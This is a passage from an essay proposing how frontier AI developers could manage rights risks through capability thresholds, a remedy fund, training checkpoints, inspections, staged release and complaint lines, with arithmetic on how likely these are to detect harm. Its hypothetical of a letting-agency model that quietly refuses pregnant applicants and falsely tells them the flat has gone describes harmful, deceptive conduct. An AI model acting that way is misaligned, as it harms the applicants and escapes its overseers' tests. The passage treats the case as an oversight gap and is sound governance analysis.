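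For each dangerous ability, the developer writes down a threshold test result, the people the ability would put at risk, someone who can speak for them, and what it will do if the model reaches the threshold. For telephone fraud, it could recruit 1,000 volunteers who agree to receive a test call sometime during the month. If more than 20 of them gave the model a password, the developer would block the model's calls to anyone who had not agreed to receive them. A charity for fraud victims would help choose the threshold of 20 and see the results.

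If an AI model could help someone make biological weapons, the whole public is at risk. A randomly selected panel could discuss how much risk is acceptable, while virologists design the tests. If a model could automate AI research, the developer may be unable to say whose rights are at stake. It should still keep the threshold but leave the entry for affected people blank, because inventing a group of victims would make the document look more complete than it is.

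Nine months is a short time for consultation. The OECD accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may have to consult people about its work in general and hold separate discussions only for the riskiest products. A new frontier model would clearly need its own discussions, but the developer could save time by keeping the same advisers from one model to the next.

**Remedy fund.** Before training starts, the developer pays $40 million, which is 2% of its $2 billion training budget, into a fund. Independent trustees run the fund and can pay victims who never filed a complaint, without proof that the developer was careless. The money would fully compensate 8,000 fraud victims who had lost $5,000 each. After a million deaths it would provide only $40 per victim, so the fund cannot replace the thresholds. Paying in advance would at least avoid the delay that Rana Plaza's victims faced.

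**Checkpoints.** The developer tests unfinished versions of the model during training. Each further improvement takes a larger increase in computing power, so it makes sense to test each time the total used so far has tripled. In a 108-day run at a steady pace, that means testing on days 4, 12, 36 and 108. The last gap would be 72 days, two-thirds of the run, so the developer should add tests in between.

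If a test result crosses a threshold, training stops until the planned safeguards are in place. An unfinished model often performs worse than it will after the final stages of training, so the developer should set these thresholds lower than the ones for release. Even then, the developer might miss an ability that appears only when someone gives the finished model better tools.

**Outside inspection.** An independent body assigns inspectors at random and pays them from a fund that all participating developers contribute to, as the regulator did with auditors in Gujarat. A second team repeats some of the tests. The inspectors spend at least a third of their time on things not on the developer's list, because the boiler explosion in Bangladesh showed that a good inspection programme can miss a hazard outside its remit.

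Large customers agree in advance not to buy the model if the inspectors find a serious problem that the developer has not fixed. Their leverage is uncertain because only a few companies make such models, and the OECD acknowledges that customers may be unable to stop buying from them, or may find it difficult. But refusing a new model is easier than giving up one a business already depends on.

Joint action by customers could also raise concerns under competition law. The OECD says credible initiatives on responsible business are not inherently in tension with competition law and usually don't breach it. It advises companies to consult the competition authorities if they are unsure and to be open about what they have agreed. An agreement limited to published safety findings would be easier to defend than one that also covered prices.

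**Conditions on release.** For the first 90 days, the developer sells access to 1,000 organisations whose records it has checked, and keeps the model on its own computers. If each organisation has 20 conversations a day with the model, together they will have 1.8 million in that time.

Suppose the model has an unanticipated ability that causes harm once in every 100,000 conversations. The trial would produce about 18 cases on average. If users notice and report one case in ten, the developer can expect about two reports and has a 17% chance of receiving none. If the harm occurs only once in 10 million conversations, there is an 84% chance that it will not happen at all during the trial. At that rate, a general release with 50 million conversations a day would produce about five cases daily. Gradual release is therefore a poor way to find rare problems, although it works well for common ones.

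**Monitoring and complaints.** The developer writes a rule requiring it to review its decision to release the model within a fixed number of days of a serious complaint, a new way of getting more capability out of the model, or a change in the baseline figures. Someone outside the sales department has the power to suspend the model. The complaint line must be open to people who have never used the model, since those who receive fraudulent calls are not the developer's customers. The developer also publishes what it changed as a result.

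### A harm that would still get through

Suppose letting agencies use the model to answer enquiries about flats. Without anyone asking it to, the model has learned to recognise from small features of a message that the writer is probably pregnant. It offers viewings to 27% of these women and 30% of other applicants. The women it turns down receive a polite reply saying that the flat has gone.

In this example, nobody had described the ability, so it was in none of the scenarios and had no threshold. It was also too weak to show up in ordinary tests. The agencies saw nothing unusual during the trial release, and the women had no reason to complain. An inspector would have to think of comparing pregnant women with others, and would then need about 3,500 enquiries from each of the two groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

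Some of the procedure would still help. If a researcher discovered the pattern three years later, the developer could correct the model, and the agencies' records might show which women had been refused viewings. The fund could compensate those women, though it would be too late for them to get the flats. Women who had moved or used an agency that kept no records might never find out that they had been affected.

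The procedure could also fail to prevent a sudden catastrophe if nobody had anticipated the capability behind it. The developer's general precautions might limit the damage, but a complaint line would come too late if the first incident killed thousands of people. Thieves who copied the model during training could use it without meeting any of the release conditions, so the developer has to secure it from the start of training.

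### Objections to the combined procedure

Experience in garment factories suggests that companies could follow all seven steps on paper without changing anything in practice. The steps also require staff, and Petterson cites a 2025 McKinsey survey of organisations using AI in which 17% of respondents reported staff reductions in risk, legal and compliance work, and 26% expected reductions in the following year.

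This is the most serious objection, and more documentation would not answer it. The steps most likely to have an effect are those that are hard to fake, such as paying into the fund, giving up the choice of inspector and losing customers after a bad report. The developer could also publish how many decisions its assessments had changed. If ten assessments in a row changed nothing, outsiders would have good reason to look more closely, although the developer's plans might have been excellent. None of this works if the developer can drop a step whenever a competitor gets ahead, so the agreement would have to bind several developers, or the law would have to require these steps.

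Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) reports that Türk has called for independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI. A critic might object that treating the end of humanity as a rights violation stretches the language of human rights too far, because human rights protect individuals from specific wrongs, and that it adds nothing to the case for preventing it.

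The critic is mistaken about an epidemic, because everyone it killed would lose the right to life, and the number of deaths does not make that right irrelevant. If the danger is treated as a human rights matter, the developer must ask who bears the risk, cannot offset their losses against other people's gains, and owes a remedy if it contributed to the harm. But rights analysis does not provide methods for testing a model, and it is less useful where the loss has no identifiable victim. If humanity died out, many people who would otherwise have lived would never be born, and on most accounts nobody has a right to be born. A developer can still have strong reasons to prevent that loss, even if it violates nobody's rights.

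The scenarios and biological tests could also take attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, because planning for catastrophes is more exciting than reading complaints about housing applications. Conversely, thousands of ordinary complaints could overwhelm staff who should be testing for biological weapons risks. The separate budget for existing harms would help with both problems.

Many precautions also address both present harms and possible future catastrophes. A limit on what one account can do would slow a fraudster as well as someone attacking a power grid, and the same complaint line could receive reports of a biased housing decision and of a model behaving strangely. The developer should still publish how much it spends on each kind of harm. If almost all the money goes to preventing catastrophes, housing applicants and fraud victims will have evidence that the harms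 they face are being neglected.
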